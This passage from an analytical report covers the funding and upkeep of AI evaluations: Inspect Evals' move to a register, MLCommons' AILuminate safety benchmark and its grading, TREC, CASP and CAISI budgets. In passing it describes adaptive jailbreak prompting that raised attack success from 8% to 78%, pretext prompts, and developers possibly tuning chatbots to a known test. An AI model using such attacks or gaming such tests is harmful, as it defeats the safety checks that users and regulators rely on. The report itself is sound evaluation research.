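Funding the full team for a year would cost about $490,000, which is an ordinary sum for a large foundation and within the $200,000 to $5 million range of Open Philanthropy's last call for evaluation proposals. The SafeBench prize fund would have paid for about six months of the team's work. Open Philanthropy had already funded the coordination of the volunteer groups that ported new benchmarks, while AISI paid for development and maintenance.

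Bridge funding like this is quick to arrange, but it depends on a few people being willing to give at the right moment. It also requires managers to raise money when they could be supervising repairs. At least one developer of the underlying Inspect software has been in a similar position. In Manifund's *1 month full time contributing software to inspect*, he asks for another $10,000 to cover the next month while he looks for long-term funding. Meridian Labs, which makes tools for Inspect, had based parts of two of its packages on his code.

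### The change of May 2026

The project kept growing after its bridge funding ended. By spring 2026 it had more than 120 evaluations, a third more than in September 2025. Jay, the project's head of technology and standards, wrote in a forum comment no later than April that Arcadia was still maintaining the collection for AISI but that a restructure was under way. He didn't know how it would turn out or whether the team was still hiring.

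On 8 May 2026 the maintainers stopped accepting code for new evaluations. They would keep the existing ones and accept repairs to them, but anyone with a new evaluation would have to host its code elsewhere and list it in a public register. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* explains that maintaining quality and compatibility in a single package "was not sustainable".

The maintainers give two reasons for replacing one large collection with a register. First, evaluations need fixed versions of outside software to give the same results over time, but different evaluations may need different versions, and users want to install everything together. Second, careful checking made the evaluations more reliable but took so long that it discouraged people from contributing. The maintainers compare their decision with the same change at Helm, a software-installation tool unrelated to Stanford's HELM.

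More money would have helped with the checking, since a larger team could have reviewed more code. It would have helped less with conflicts between software versions, which tend to multiply as a package grows. The explanation doesn't mention funding, and the project's 2026 guides don't give a budget or name a new long-term funder, so it is unclear whether anyone took up Hobbhahn and Nanda's suggestion.

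An entry in the register is a short file that gives the evaluation's web location and one exact version of its code. Users download that version and install it separately, so a change to one evaluation can't break another. When an evaluation's code improves, its developers or someone else must update the entry before the register shows the new version. The Inspect Evals guide to the register sets a few basic requirements, such as marking each task in the standard way.

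Automated checks confirm that the code is public, that the chosen version exists and that the entry doesn't duplicate another. For new entries and important changes, an AI model also checks that the entry has a working dataset and scoring rule, that its description is accurate, and that it contains no dangerous code, such as programs that steal passwords. These checks take much less staff time than a full review, but they run only when someone submits or edits an entry, so they won't detect an evaluation that later stops working because a company has changed its API.

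Researchers who create new benchmarks are therefore responsible for most of the upkeep again, which is already difficult for students and academics. The register provides a standard format and a place where users can find their benchmarks, but not an engineer to repair them. The maintainers plan to show more information about each evaluation's quality, which would at least help users avoid neglected ones.

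Other groups have begun to share the work. Generality Labs maintains a template for writing evaluations that includes much of the guidance once in Inspect Evals. UK AISI's *Evals* lists a second collection of tests, Inspect Harbor, which Meridian Labs hosts. This makes the field less dependent on one team, but users may again have to work out which version of a benchmark to trust.

### A common format for results

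Even well-maintained code doesn't make results easy to share. Abbas and colleagues wanted a common database of trusted results, so that organisations wouldn't each have to pay to reproduce the same scores. In the first half of 2026, Founders Pledge gave the EvalEval Coalition $63,000 towards something similar. The coalition has about 400 members and is hosted by Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and the research group EleutherAI.

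The coalition had already created a standard format for recording evaluation results, and CAISI has adopted it. A record in this format is meant to include the test conditions. The grant pays for Eval Cards, a public dashboard where researchers and policymakers can read and compare the results.

This could prevent some of the confusion around AgentDojo, because a reader who saw its two different scores for GPT-4o could check which benchmark version and agent software each tester had used.

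The grant is much smaller than the others Founders Pledge made for evaluation in the same period. Those were $500,000 to FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research, mainly to develop and run tests of whether models manipulate people, for use by the European Union's AI Office. The $63,000 for shared infrastructure was about 8% of the $763,000 total. The grant also covers the launch of a new dashboard, but Founders Pledge doesn't mention money to keep it up to date afterwards.

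## AILuminate, funded by an industry consortium

MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs AILuminate, a safety benchmark for chatbots. Member companies pay MLCommons yearly dues, so it has a steadier income than the Inspect Evals team had from three-month contracts. But some of the companies that help run MLCommons also make chatbots that it grades.

MLCommons grew out of MLPerf, a project started in 2018 to compare how fast computers train and run AI models. Percy Liang of Stanford, one of HELM's authors, is also one of AILuminate's three chairs.

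### What AILuminate measures

AILuminate sends a chatbot one request at a time and checks whether the reply breaks a written standard. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, describe version 1.0, which covers 12 hazard categories in three groups:

- Physical hazards: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons such as nerve gas.
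- Non-physical hazards: nonviolent crimes, hate, defamation, privacy and intellectual property.
- Hazards that depend on the setting: sexual content, and advice on health, law, money or elections that comes without a warning.

The request for a fake bank message would come under nonviolent crimes, which include fraud. Version 1.0 has 24,000 prompts in English, half for practice and half for the official test, with 1,000 per category in each half. Some are direct requests, and others use a simple pretext, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. None imitates an expert who adapts the attack to the chatbot's replies.

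MLCommons describes the prompts as human-authored, but language models may have helped produce some of them. According to Ghosh and colleagues, each of the three contracted companies that supplied the prompts had to record whether a language model had generated or translated any part of a prompt.

MLCommons keeps the official prompts secret so that developers can't train on them. Anyone can read a tenth of the practice set, and the rest is available on request. MLCommons also holds reserve prompts, which it can move into the official set while watching for signs that developers have tuned their models to the old ones.

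Several judge models grade each reply. MLCommons doesn't reveal which ones or how it combines their verdicts, because a developer could use the same judges to filter its chatbot's replies and get a perfect score without making the model safer.

A chatbot's score, S, is the percentage of its replies that break the standard. For most grades, what matters is how S compares with the score of a reference system:

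S* = S (chatbot) / S (reference)

| Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Excellent | S is at most 0.1% |
| Very Good | S* is at most 0.5 |
| Good | S* is between 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Fair | S* is at least 1.5 but below 3 |
| Poor | S* is 3 or more |

To set the reference, MLCommons finds the two safest models that are fairly open and have fewer than 15 billion parameters, and uses the worse of their scores. The reference should get harder to match as small models improve. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's replies break the standard and the reference score is also 1%, so the chatbot gets a Good. If better small models bring the reference down to 0.6%, the chatbot's ratio rises to 1.67 and its grade falls to Fair, though its behaviour hasn't changed. HELM's win rates had a similar problem, but MLCommons intends this effect because it makes the grading stricter over time.

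The top grade, Excellent, is very sensitive to mistakes by the judges. MLCommons tuned them to miss as few harmful replies as possible, so they wrongly flag a fairly large number of harmless ones. The limit for an Excellent is 0.1%, or 12 replies on 12,000 prompts, so a chatbot that never broke the standard would miss the grade if the judges wrongly flagged 13 of its replies.

### Releases up to mid-2026

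MLCommons has published two finished language versions and two drafts:

| Release | Coverage | Published results |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, English | Text conversations | 15 named systems |
| Safety, French | Text conversations | 3 named systems |
| Safety, Simplified Chinese (v0.5 demo) | Text conversations | 15 anonymous systems |
| Jailbreak (v0.5 draft) | Attacks in English, using text alone or text with images | Anonymous open-weight models |

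The English and French release has inconsistent version numbers. MLCommons' FAQ, *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, calls it v1.1, while the results tables and a June 2026 MLCommons overview call it v1.0. The overview listed Chinese and Hindi as still in development.

The Jailbreak benchmark covers part of what version 1.0 left out. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval automatically adjusted a prompt to suit its target and raised the success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. A fixed list of prompts, even a new one, will miss attacks of this kind. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* describes other MLCommons teams' work on tests for agents and for models that handle images.

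The public table of English results has not kept up with new models. In September 2025, MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* still listed only systems from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so buyers and regulators could not find a grade there for any model released in 2025. HELM Safety, by contrast, added at least 57 models in about a year. The comparison is slightly unfair to AILuminate, because developers can also run a practice version with the private judges and keep the results to themselves.

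### Who pays

MLCommons is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the American tax category for business leagues. Its finances appear in ProPublica's *Mlcommons Association*, a summary of its tax filings:

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $1.37 million | $0.60 million | $0.77 million |
| 2021 | $2.32 million | $1.37 million | $1.72 million |
| 2022 | $2.99 million | $1.69 million | $3.68 million |
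| 2023 | $4.14 million | $2.91 million | $4.91 million |
| 2024 | $7.82 million | $8.17 million | $4.55 million |

These totals cover all of MLCommons's work, including MLPerf, and the summary gives no separate figure for AILuminate. AILuminate probably accounts for some of the sharp rise in spending in 2024, since the newest systems in the English table date from late that year. MLCommons ended 2024 with enough net assets to cover nearly seven months of spending at that year's rate, while Inspect Evals had no such reserve when its contract shrank.

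Members pay according to their size. MLCommons' *Get Involved* lists annual dues of $90,000 and a joining fee of the same amount for companies with at least 500 full-time employees. For companies with 10 to 499 employees, each is $18,000. Academics, individuals and the smallest companies pay nothing. An older list, MLCommons' *Join Our Community*, gave the price for large companies as $75,000. MLCommons announced an increase from June 2025, so the current rates may be higher than $90,000 and $18,000. One large member's annual dues would pay for two and a half years of upkeep for the cost model's invented benchmark.

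Dues probably aren't the only large source of income. The 2024 filing records $7.54 million from "program services" and nothing from donations. Yearly dues alone would reach that sum only if about 100 large companies paid $75,000 each. That seems too many, since MLCommons' *Our Members* puts total membership at more than 125, including academics. Joining fees would make up part of the difference, and the total may also include payments from sponsors.

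MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI* thanks AILuminate's sponsors for making the safety benchmarks possible and asks for more funding, but gives no amounts. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit that develops testing tools, helped build the benchmark and leads the Chinese-language work. Volunteers led the eight teams that developed version 1.0. Testing fees could be another source of funding, but MLCommons doesn't give a price in its public answers and asks companies that want an official test to fill in a form.

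MLCommons spends its money mostly on contractors. Cause IQ's *Mlcommons Association*, another summary of its filings, shows no employees in 2022 and lists the executive director, lawyers and engineers among the professional services MLCommons bought. The 2024 filing still shows no salaries. An outside management company runs most meetings and handles the finances, according to Siviq's extract from the filing.

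MLCommons has partly solved the free-rider problem by charging companies for things it can withhold, such as a vote, a place in the closed working groups and the right to submit results to its benchmarks. Anyone can read the results for free. Chip makers and cloud companies have a commercial reason to want official speed results, but the AILuminate working group is open to non-members, so a company can help shape the safety test without paying dues. The speed tests probably bring in some of the money that maintains the safety benchmark, though the published accounts aren't detailed enough to confirm it.

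### The plan for continuous upkeep

In April 2026 MLCommons announced the Continuous Prompt Stewardship System, which is meant to replace prompts when measurements show they are no longer useful. Until then, MLCommons had promised only to add or replace prompts "from time to time". The system is mostly a plan. MLCommons was building the first working parts during 2026 and had not yet published the paper with its detailed criteria.

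| Job | What version 1.0 had | What the new system should add |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing prompts | A reserve set | Measurements of each prompt that trigger its replacement |
| Keeping the set balanced | 1,000 prompts per hazard category | New checks on coverage, difficulty and variety of language after every change |
| Writing prompts | Three contracted suppliers | Staff, members' volunteers, verified outsiders and hired specialists, all of whom must qualify first |
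| Grading unclear cases | Human review as needed | Qualified reviewers for prompts that confuse the judge models |
| Checking by people | Ratings of a small share of replies | A target for how many prompts people have checked, tracked by category |
| Keeping records | Suppliers' notes on each prompt | The author, date, method and reason for including each prompt |

The rebalancing is a repeating cycle of retiring and replacing prompts. If maintainers retired 200 of the 1,000 prompts about nonviolent crimes, including most of the difficult ones about fraud, the system would detect the gap and order new fraud prompts of about the same difficulty from the next group of writers.

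MLCommons compares its plan for contributors to Wikimedia's, in which people earn more trust as they show they can follow shared standards. A wider range of writers should produce more natural and varied prompts than three suppliers could, but training the writers and checking their submissions also takes more work. Inspect Evals stopped accepting new evaluations partly because careful checking took so long, and MLCommons could have the same problem.

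The human reviewers would address a large source of error. MLCommons cites Messing (2026), who attributed 44% to 61% of the variance in safety measurements to disagreement between judge models over individual items. Other benchmarks usually drop the prompts that judges disagree on, or keep them and accept unreliable grades. MLCommons wants to keep them and have people settle the grades, because unclear requests often test the most difficult boundaries.

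The testing channels seem to be further along than the rest, since MLCommons describes them as already in use. Thousands of harmful requests from one account would normally set off a company's abuse detection, so MLCommons makes agreements with companies to allow its test prompts. A volunteer or a small university team would struggle to negotiate such agreements. However, a company may be able to recognise the official test as it arrives. The prompts also pass through the company's computers, so their secrecy depends partly on the company not recording them.

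### When to replace a prompt

MLCommons plans to base its measurements on item response theory, a method that examiners use for tests such as the SAT, the American university entrance exam. HELM's adaptive testing used the simplest version, the Rasch model. A common extension gives each prompt a second number:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability that a chatbot answers the prompt safely. θ is the chatbot's overall level of safety, and b is the prompt's difficulty. The extra number, a, measures how sharply the prompt separates safer chatbots from less safe ones. It is close to zero for a confusing prompt that safe and unsafe chatbots fail about equally often.

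The formula also gives the amount of information that one answer adds to the estimate of θ:

information = a² P(1 − P)

When a is 1, a prompt that a chatbot answers safely half the time has information of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With the same a, a prompt that it answers safely 98% of the time has information of 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196, so a thousand prompts of this second kind provide about as much information as 78 of the first kind.

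This difference affects how precisely maintainers can compare chatbots. The standard error of θ is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. A thousand prompts with P at 50% give a standard error of 0.06, and a thousand with P at 98% give 0.23, nearly four times as large. As models improve and P rises across the set, the maintainers pay for the same number of runs and learn less from them. Replacing the easiest prompts with harder ones restores precision without lengthening the test.

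The calculation is a limited guide to safety testing. Easy prompts are of little use for ranking good chatbots, but they can still reveal serious failures, as one did with GPT-4 Turbo on HELM Safety. Maintainers who kept only the most informative prompts could miss a new model's basic failures.

Rotation can also change what the score means. If a chatbot answers half the prompts safely 98% of the time and the other half safely 50% of the time, 26% of its replies break the standard. If all the prompts were as easy as the first half, the figure would be 2%. Most AILuminate grades partly correct for this because the reference models are tested on the same prompts, but the 0.1% limit for an Excellent grade is fixed. Keeping the mix of difficulties steady therefore matters as much as finding the stale prompts.

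Estimating how difficult each prompt is also takes a lot of data. Stanford CRFM used results from 183 models to estimate the difficulty of HELM's questions, while AILuminate's English table has only 15 systems. If all 15 answer a prompt safely, the maintainers learn that it is easy for current models but can't estimate how easy. MLCommons could also use results from private tests, and will probably need to.

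### Companies that pay for a test of their own products

AILuminate grades models made by companies that are closely involved in running it. Peter Mattson, the president of MLCommons and another of the benchmark's three chairs, works at Google. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta have had people in the working group, and companies that sponsored version 1.0 could choose to have their systems included. Company members can vote on how MLCommons operates. A large charity or government agency pays the same dues as a large company but has no vote, although academics can vote without paying.

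MLCommons replies that its directors have a legal duty to the organisation and its mission, that it defines its tests through an open process, and that several outside companies write the prompts. It also plans to analyse the results for unfairness and believes there is "little to no long-term incentive" to cheat. At the start of each official meeting, directors and others who have signed conflict-of-interest forms get a reminder to report changes.

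Having three suppliers makes it hard for one AI company to influence the prompts, and two of the three chairs are academics. But the directors' duty is to a business league, which exists to improve conditions for business. The claim about incentives is the weakest of these replies, because MLCommons wants buyers to use the grades, and a company that sells chatbots would gain from a better grade. MLCommons has rules against tuning a system to the test, with penalties that include a permanent ban, so it evidently expects that some developers may try.

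The English results show no obvious favouritism. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4o both got a Good, while two Anthropic models and small models from Google and Microsoft got a Very Good. Mistral's two models got a Fair without their optional moderation. The only Poor went to OLMo, a non-profit's model that MLCommons had included as an older, less safety-trained comparison. But with only five grades, a modest bias could easily go unnoticed.

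Influence over the rules is harder to detect than influence over a single grade. Because the reference comes from the two best small models, at least two systems will always get a Good or better, however unsafe systems are overall. In the French results from MLCommons, the two small models listed both got a Good. If they were also the reference models, the rules guaranteed them at least that grade. Only the top grade has a fixed standard, and an industry that bases its pass mark on its own products could set it too low.

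Companies can also avoid a public grade. MLCommons lists three systems, from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, that qualified for testing but don't appear in its French results. Their makers had either prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to leave out the results. The list for the Chinese results is the same. The AILuminate paper's first author works at NVIDIA. Naming the companies puts some pressure on them, but readers still don't know whether the missing systems would have scored badly.

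Secrecy makes outside checks harder. After an official test, even the developer gets only a grade report and can't see which prompts its chatbot failed. Unlike HELM, AILuminate doesn't publish the replies, so outsiders can't regrade them. They can inspect the public prompts, run the open-source testing software with a different judge, and compare the result with the official grade. Since MLCommons drew the practice and official prompts from the same pool, a large gap would suggest a problem, but outsiders couldn't tell whether the judges, the hidden prompts or a change to the chatbot had caused it.

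MLCommons argues that it can earn trust by publishing its methods while keeping only the prompts private. This is reasonable, because the test would lose much of its value if the prompts leaked. The argument would be more convincing if an outside auditor could examine the hidden prompts and a sample of grades under a confidentiality agreement.

The main outside assessment so far is BenchRisk, which gave AILuminate the highest overall score of 26 benchmarks. The two projects have close ties, although MLCommons calls BenchRisk independent. According to MLCommons' *Resources*, observers from the AILuminate working group helped researchers at the UL Research Institutes, a non-profit safety organisation, create a method for rating benchmarks. BenchRisk appears to be a later version of that method. Sean McGregor, one of the AILuminate paper's main authors, works at the institutes. The paper includes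 an early version of the rating questionnaire, with answers confirmed by two people identified only as "Peter and Kurt", names that match Mattson and Kurt Bollacker, an MLCommons author.

The questionnaire is still useful because it records precautions that MLCommons had not taken. For example, MLCommons was not searching the internet for leaked test prompts, and it had not planted marker text in the prompts to show whether a developer had trained on them.

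## TREC and CASP, evaluations paid for by public agencies

Two older scientific evaluations set a new test every round, whereas MLCommons plans to replace AILuminate's prompts a few at a time. TREC (the Text REtrieval Conference) has tested search software every year since 1992, and CASP (the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has tested predictions of protein shapes every two years since 1994. US government agencies supported both for decades.

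For each round of a recurring evaluation, the organisers collect new test material that participants haven't seen, and everyone answers by a deadline. A standing benchmark such as HELM Safety keeps the same questions and adds models one by one, which leaves it open to contamination and saturation.

### TREC's yearly test

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs TREC and sponsors it jointly with the Department of Defense, according to NIST's *About TREC*. TREC had defence funding from the beginning. In 1990 the defence research agency DARPA asked NIST for a test collection of about a million documents, which NIST describes as 100 times larger than any other publicly available. Twenty-eight research groups took part in the first TREC. The 33rd took place online in November 2024, according to NIST's *Impact*.

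Each year NIST gives participants large collections of documents and new search questions. Participants run their own software and send back ranked lists of the documents it finds. People then judge whether those documents answer the questions.

The collections are too large for anyone to read in full, so TREC usually relies on pooling. NIST combines the top documents from each participant's list, and assessors judge everything in the pool. Suppose one system's top three documents are A, B and C, and another's are B, C and D. The assessors read four documents instead of six, and their judgments of B and C count for both systems. But they never see a relevant document that every system missed, so nobody can calculate what share of all the relevant documents a system found.

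New questions remove most contamination, because no system can have trained on judgments the assessors haven't made yet. After the round, anyone can download the test collections and scoring software from TREC's website. NIST says this lets a "relatively small government investment" reach far more people than the participants. But old collections are as open to contamination as any other public benchmark.

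TREC also has an estimate of its economic return, which few benchmarks have. In *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program*, Rowe, Wood and colleagues (2010) at RTI International, a research institute, found that every dollar from NIST and its partners produced at least $3.35 to $5.07 in benefits for researchers. They surveyed search researchers in companies and universities, who were best able to provide the necessary data, according to NIST's *Supporting Statement* (2009).

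The estimate is rough. NIST commissioned the study, and people who use a free service may overstate its value to them. But Rowe and colleagues thought the full benefits well exceeded those they had counted. Even if the true return were half their lower figure, TREC would have been worth more than it cost.

The implications for safety benchmarks are less clear. The ratio covers the whole programme, so it doesn't give the return on an extra dollar of upkeep. Some of TREC's benefits were commercial, and IBM, for example, credited it with helping to improve the company's products. The main benefit of a safety benchmark is the harm it prevents, and the monetary value of that would be hard to estimate by surveying the benchmark's users.

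### How CASP gets unpublished answers

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and measuring that shape in a laboratory can take years. CASP tests whether software can predict the shape from the sequence of amino acids. CASP (2026) set out this timetable for the 17th round:

| Planned date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| Late April to 31 July | Organisers release sequences of proteins and other molecules whose structures are still unpublished |
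| 31 August | Participants finish submitting predictions |
| 1 September | Laboratories hand over the last measured structures, in confidence if they wish |
| August to October | Independent assessors compare the predictions with the measurements |
| December (moved to 30 November) | Conference on the results begins |

CASP gets its test material from laboratories that would have measured most of the structures anyway. The laboratories have to keep their data out of papers, preprints, databases and conference talks until the prediction season ends. In return, CASP invites them to co-author papers in a special issue of a journal. CASP collected 1,300 targets (structures to predict) this way in its first sixteen rounds.

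In the 2024 round of CASP, 56 laboratory groups from 15 countries provided 101 targets, and 110 research groups sent in more than 128,000 predictions, according to *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (2026). The answers are kept secret, so they stay out of training data, but a model may still have learned from similar published structures. In several categories, CASP asks for targets without close published relatives, which makes this less likely.

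CASP has also survived saturation. Its main score runs from 0 to 100. Chen's *How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs* reports that scores mostly stayed between the 30s and 50s until 2020, when Google DeepMind's AlphaFold repeatedly reached the 90s. A fixed set of single proteins would then have been little use for comparing the best systems, but CASP moved on to harder problems, such as how antibodies attach to their targets. Its rule of thumb is that a structure AlphaFold3 can model well is probably unsuitable.

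This makes suitable targets harder to find, as the organisers acknowledge. *The Benchmark Ceiling* predicts the same problem for AI benchmarks. The changes also make progress harder to follow. CASP's assessors reuse the previous round's scoring criteria where they can, but the targets are still different.

CASP's assessors can't compete in the part they judge. CASP pays no prize money, so participants compete mainly for recognition, which can be considerable. AlphaFold's results at CASP later led to a Nobel Prize.

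An evaluation that runs in new rounds still has to maintain its software. *Updates to the CASP Infrastructure in 2024* (Kryshtafovych, Milostan and colleagues, 2025) is an entire paper about the changes for one round. In 2026 CASP stopped accepting predictions by email, so participants who had used email had to switch to a web form or an API.

### CASP's funding after May 2025

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) supported CASP from 1994 to 2025, according to *AI for scientific discovery is a social problem* (2026). The last grant went to the University of California, Davis, where CASP co-founder Krzysztof Fidelis works. NIH's *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)* lists the award for the 2024 fiscal year as $638,990.

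At that rate, a two-year round costs NIH about $1.28 million, or roughly $12,700 per target and $10 per prediction. These figures leave out the laboratory work, the participants' computing, and any assessors' time that the grant doesn't cover. The yearly award is about 18 times the cost model's $36,000 for upkeep, and about 1.3 times what the full Inspect Evals team would cost.

In September 2024, CASP told participants that it didn't expect to pay for its most successful predictors to attend the conference, because of an "extremely tight funding situation". The grant period ended on 31 May 2025. On 19 July, CASP announced that Google DeepMind had made a "one-time unrestricted gift" to support it until it found longer-term funding. The announcement didn't give the amount.

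After three decades of public funding, CASP therefore needed the same kind of bridge funding as Inspect Evals. The donor had won CASP before and has an interest in future results, and John Jumper of Google DeepMind sits on CASP's scientific advisory board. CASP is better protected against favouritism than most AI benchmarks, because outside laboratories measure the correct answers and independent scientists do the scoring. The gift was also unrestricted, so the donor has no formal say over how CASP spends it. Still, CASP's organisers may be reluctant to offend a company whose money they might need again.

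The 2026 CASP round went ahead and had received 25,945 submissions from 186 groups partway through the season. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that a team from Tianjin had won several categories at the conference in Rome.

It is less clear who paid for it. CASP had not announced a long-term replacement for the gift on its message board by early November 2025. A year later, its website still listed an NIH institute as its sponsor, which could mean that NIH had renewed its support or that nobody had updated the page. The gift kept CASP going long enough to reach another round, but there is no good evidence yet that its long-term funding is secure.

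### What public testing of AI would cost

NIST also houses CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimated in 2026 that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do all the work on preparing for advanced AI that the Trump administration asks of it in the AI Action Plan, compared with the roughly $15 million it had.

| Part of the estimate | Cost per year | What it covers |
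|---|---|---|
| AI expertise in government | $3.5 million | Hiring researchers, joint projects, hackathons |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | Tests for weapons risks, hidden backdoors and resistance to attack; standards for matters such as secure data centres |
| Continuous monitoring and running evaluations | $13.7 million | Testing new American and foreign models, studying the results, tracking how other countries use AI |
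| Sharing findings and working with industry | $10.2 million | Briefings, international standards, contact with companies |
| Everything else | About $32 million | Support staff, overhead, contractors and computing |

Upkeep has no separate budget line. The $13.7 million would pay for testing new models, which is a large part of upkeep, and for checking whether a model failed because a question was faulty. Repairs and new questions would have to be paid for from the $24.6 million or done by staff with time to spare.

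IFP expects little maintenance, because it thinks finished tests "can run for many years before needing major updates". It therefore suggests employing more engineers at the start and later moving them to other jobs, including running the tests. This expectation looks optimistic, given how soon Terminal-Bench 2.0 needed repairs and Cybench needed harder tasks. Secrecy should reduce contamination of government tests, but it won't prevent saturation or interface drift.

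If CAISI had to spend a fifth of the development budget each year on repairs and replacements, the share used in the cost model for new items, that would come to $4.9 million, enough to pay for the full Inspect Evals team ten times over. This is only an illustration, since the development budget also covers standards.

IFP's computing estimate may also be low. It is 8% of the cost of staff and overhead, or about $5.7 million of the $84 million, whereas in the cost model computing takes up most of the budget once a benchmark tests agents on long tasks. Computing would be a smaller share at CAISI, where each staff member costs about $350,000 with overheads, but more frequent agent tests could still exceed the estimate.

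IFP is arguing for a larger CAISI, and it based its figures partly on conversations with evaluation organisations, which could benefit from higher public spending. It also gives a much smaller option, in which CAISI could run basic evaluations and set minimum standards for $26 million a year. The administration requested a similar amount, $27 million, for the 2027 financial year.

Neither budget is mainly for public benchmarks like those academics release. CAISI's tests would focus on national security, and some would draw on classified information. A public benchmark would benefit if CAISI used it and shared its fixes, as the US institute did with AgentDojo.

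### What safety benchmarks could copy

The organisers of a safety test could easily adopt CASP's rule that assessors may not judge a contest they have entered. Regular rounds would also give funders something definite to pay for, and a missed round would be obvious.

CASP's supply of new material is harder for safety benchmarks to copy. Biologists keep measuring proteins for their own reasons, but few people produce new, unpublished safety tests as a by-product of other work. The closest equivalent is in computer security, where researchers often keep a newly found software flaw secret until the software's maker has fixed it. A test could use the flaw in the short time between the fix and the full public explanation. For a set of requests like the bank message, someone would have to write every item.

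Grading chatbots for safety would also cost more than grading entries in TREC or CASP. CASP can check a predicted protein structure against laboratory measurements, but people can disagree about whether a chatbot's reply is harmful. TREC also relies on human judgment, but it pools the documents that systems find, so one judgment of a document counts for every system that found it. Chatbots rarely give identical replies, so if 20 chatbots each answer 1,000 requests, human graders may have to read nearly 20,000 replies.

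TREC and CASP also save money by letting participants run their own systems. This works because a participant can't produce a good answer without a good method. In a safety round, a developer that received the bank-message request in advance would know that its chatbot should decline, and could make sure it did. The organisers would need to run the models themselves or watch the developers do it, so CASP's $10 per prediction is a poor guide to the cost. Developers could also opt out, as three companies did from AILuminate's French results.

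AI companies release models much faster than a test on CASP's schedule could evaluate them. The 2026 round took seven months from the first targets to the conference. With yearly rounds, models released at a steady pace would wait an average of six months for the next round to start. More frequent rounds would shorten the wait but need more items. In the cost model, a new set costs $100,000, so four rounds a year would cost $400,000 in items alone. A cheaper compromise would be to keep a standing leaderboard and check its scores once a year with a round of new items.

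Public funding is also less steady than the long histories of TREC and CASP suggest. CAISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 the Commerce Secretary narrowed its focus to national security and foreign AI. After that change, the agency could have dropped a benchmark about social bias or self-harm even if its total budget had grown. A $10 million loan from a government technology fund provided part of CAISI's money, but only for 2025 and 2026. The UK government's contract for Inspect Evals was for only three months.

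An evaluation is better protected when more than one agency pays for it. Both NIST and the Department of Defense have supported TREC, while CASP got into difficulty when a single NIH grant ended. IFP notes that other agencies could buy evaluation work from CAISI, though it considers this a stopgap. It also supports a bill to create a NIST Foundation, through which companies and charities could pay for extra projects. Such a foundation could help fund an evaluation during a gap in public funding, but if the money came from AI developers, CAISI would have the same conflict of interest that CASP had with Google DeepMind.

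## Whether lack of money explains why benchmarks are abandoned

CASP needed a gift when its grant ended, and Inspect Evals needed donations when its contract shrank. Cases like these make it natural to blame a lack of money when people abandon a benchmark. The explanation has three steps:

1. Safety benchmarks fall out of use.
2. They fall out of use because upkeep stops.
3. Upkeep stops because nobody pays for it.

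Lack of money does not fully explain why benchmarks are abandoned. Many never had users, some are still popular despite being neglected, and some failed despite being well funded. Funders therefore may not be able to rescue most abandoned benchmarks by paying for maintenance.

### How many benchmarks people use

*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open datasets on language model safety, published between June 2018 and December 2024. It also examined what developers had published about the 29 model releases behind the top 50 entries on a popular leaderboard in July 2024. The developers had reported results on only 14 of the open datasets, and six of those were used for just one release.

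Comparing 14 with 144 is a little unfair, because some of the datasets came out after July 2024. But 14 is still only about a sixth of the 85 datasets that came out before 2024. Thirteen of the 29 releases included no safety results. Of the other 16, 11 relied at least partly on private data that outsiders can't examine.

Most datasets seem never to have been widely adopted, which is different from being abandoned. The popular ones lasted well. The five that developers used most all dated from 2020 or 2022, led by TruthfulQA (used in eight releases) and BBQ (six). Old questions also remain in use through new benchmarks, as 34 of the 59 datasets published in 2024 took some or all of their material from earlier ones.

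*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents BenchRisk, which measures how well a benchmark's makers have protected it against giving misleading results. The paper scores 26 benchmarks against 57 possible failures and 196 precautions. The median score for longevity was 5.5 out of 100. AILuminate scored 75, a private version of the reasoning test ARC-AGI scored 52, and no other benchmark scored above 28.

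The longevity score reflects precautions such as keeping questions secret and limiting how often developers can run the test, so it is a better guide to whether old results are still trustworthy than to whether people still use a benchmark. TruthfulQA and BBQ, the two most popular datasets in the model releases, both scored zero. McGregor and colleagues think most benchmarks score badly because academics want others to be able to repeat their work and so publish their data. A maintenance grant wouldn't change this practice, which NeurIPS encourages.

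Besides its ties to AILuminate, BenchRisk shares at least one author with an earlier MLCommons benchmark and with BBQ. The makers of three benchmarks also entered their own scores, which the BenchRisk team then confirmed. These links are a reason to be cautious about AILuminate's lead, but they don't explain the low median, since the earlier MLCommons benchmark scored only 21.

### Whether users leave when upkeep stops

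The best evidence on the condition of safety benchmarks comes from Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark of Benchmarks*. They studied 31 benchmarks released between November 2022 and November 2024 that cover jailbreaks, hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact) and prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in text that a model reads). Two doctoral researchers separately tried to run each benchmark's example scripts, with a limit of four hours for setup and debugging, and the team kept the better result. The published percentages correspond to these numbers:

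| Result | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Ran without changes | 12 |
| Ran after repairs | 9 |
| Did not run | 3 |
| Had no public code to run | 7 |

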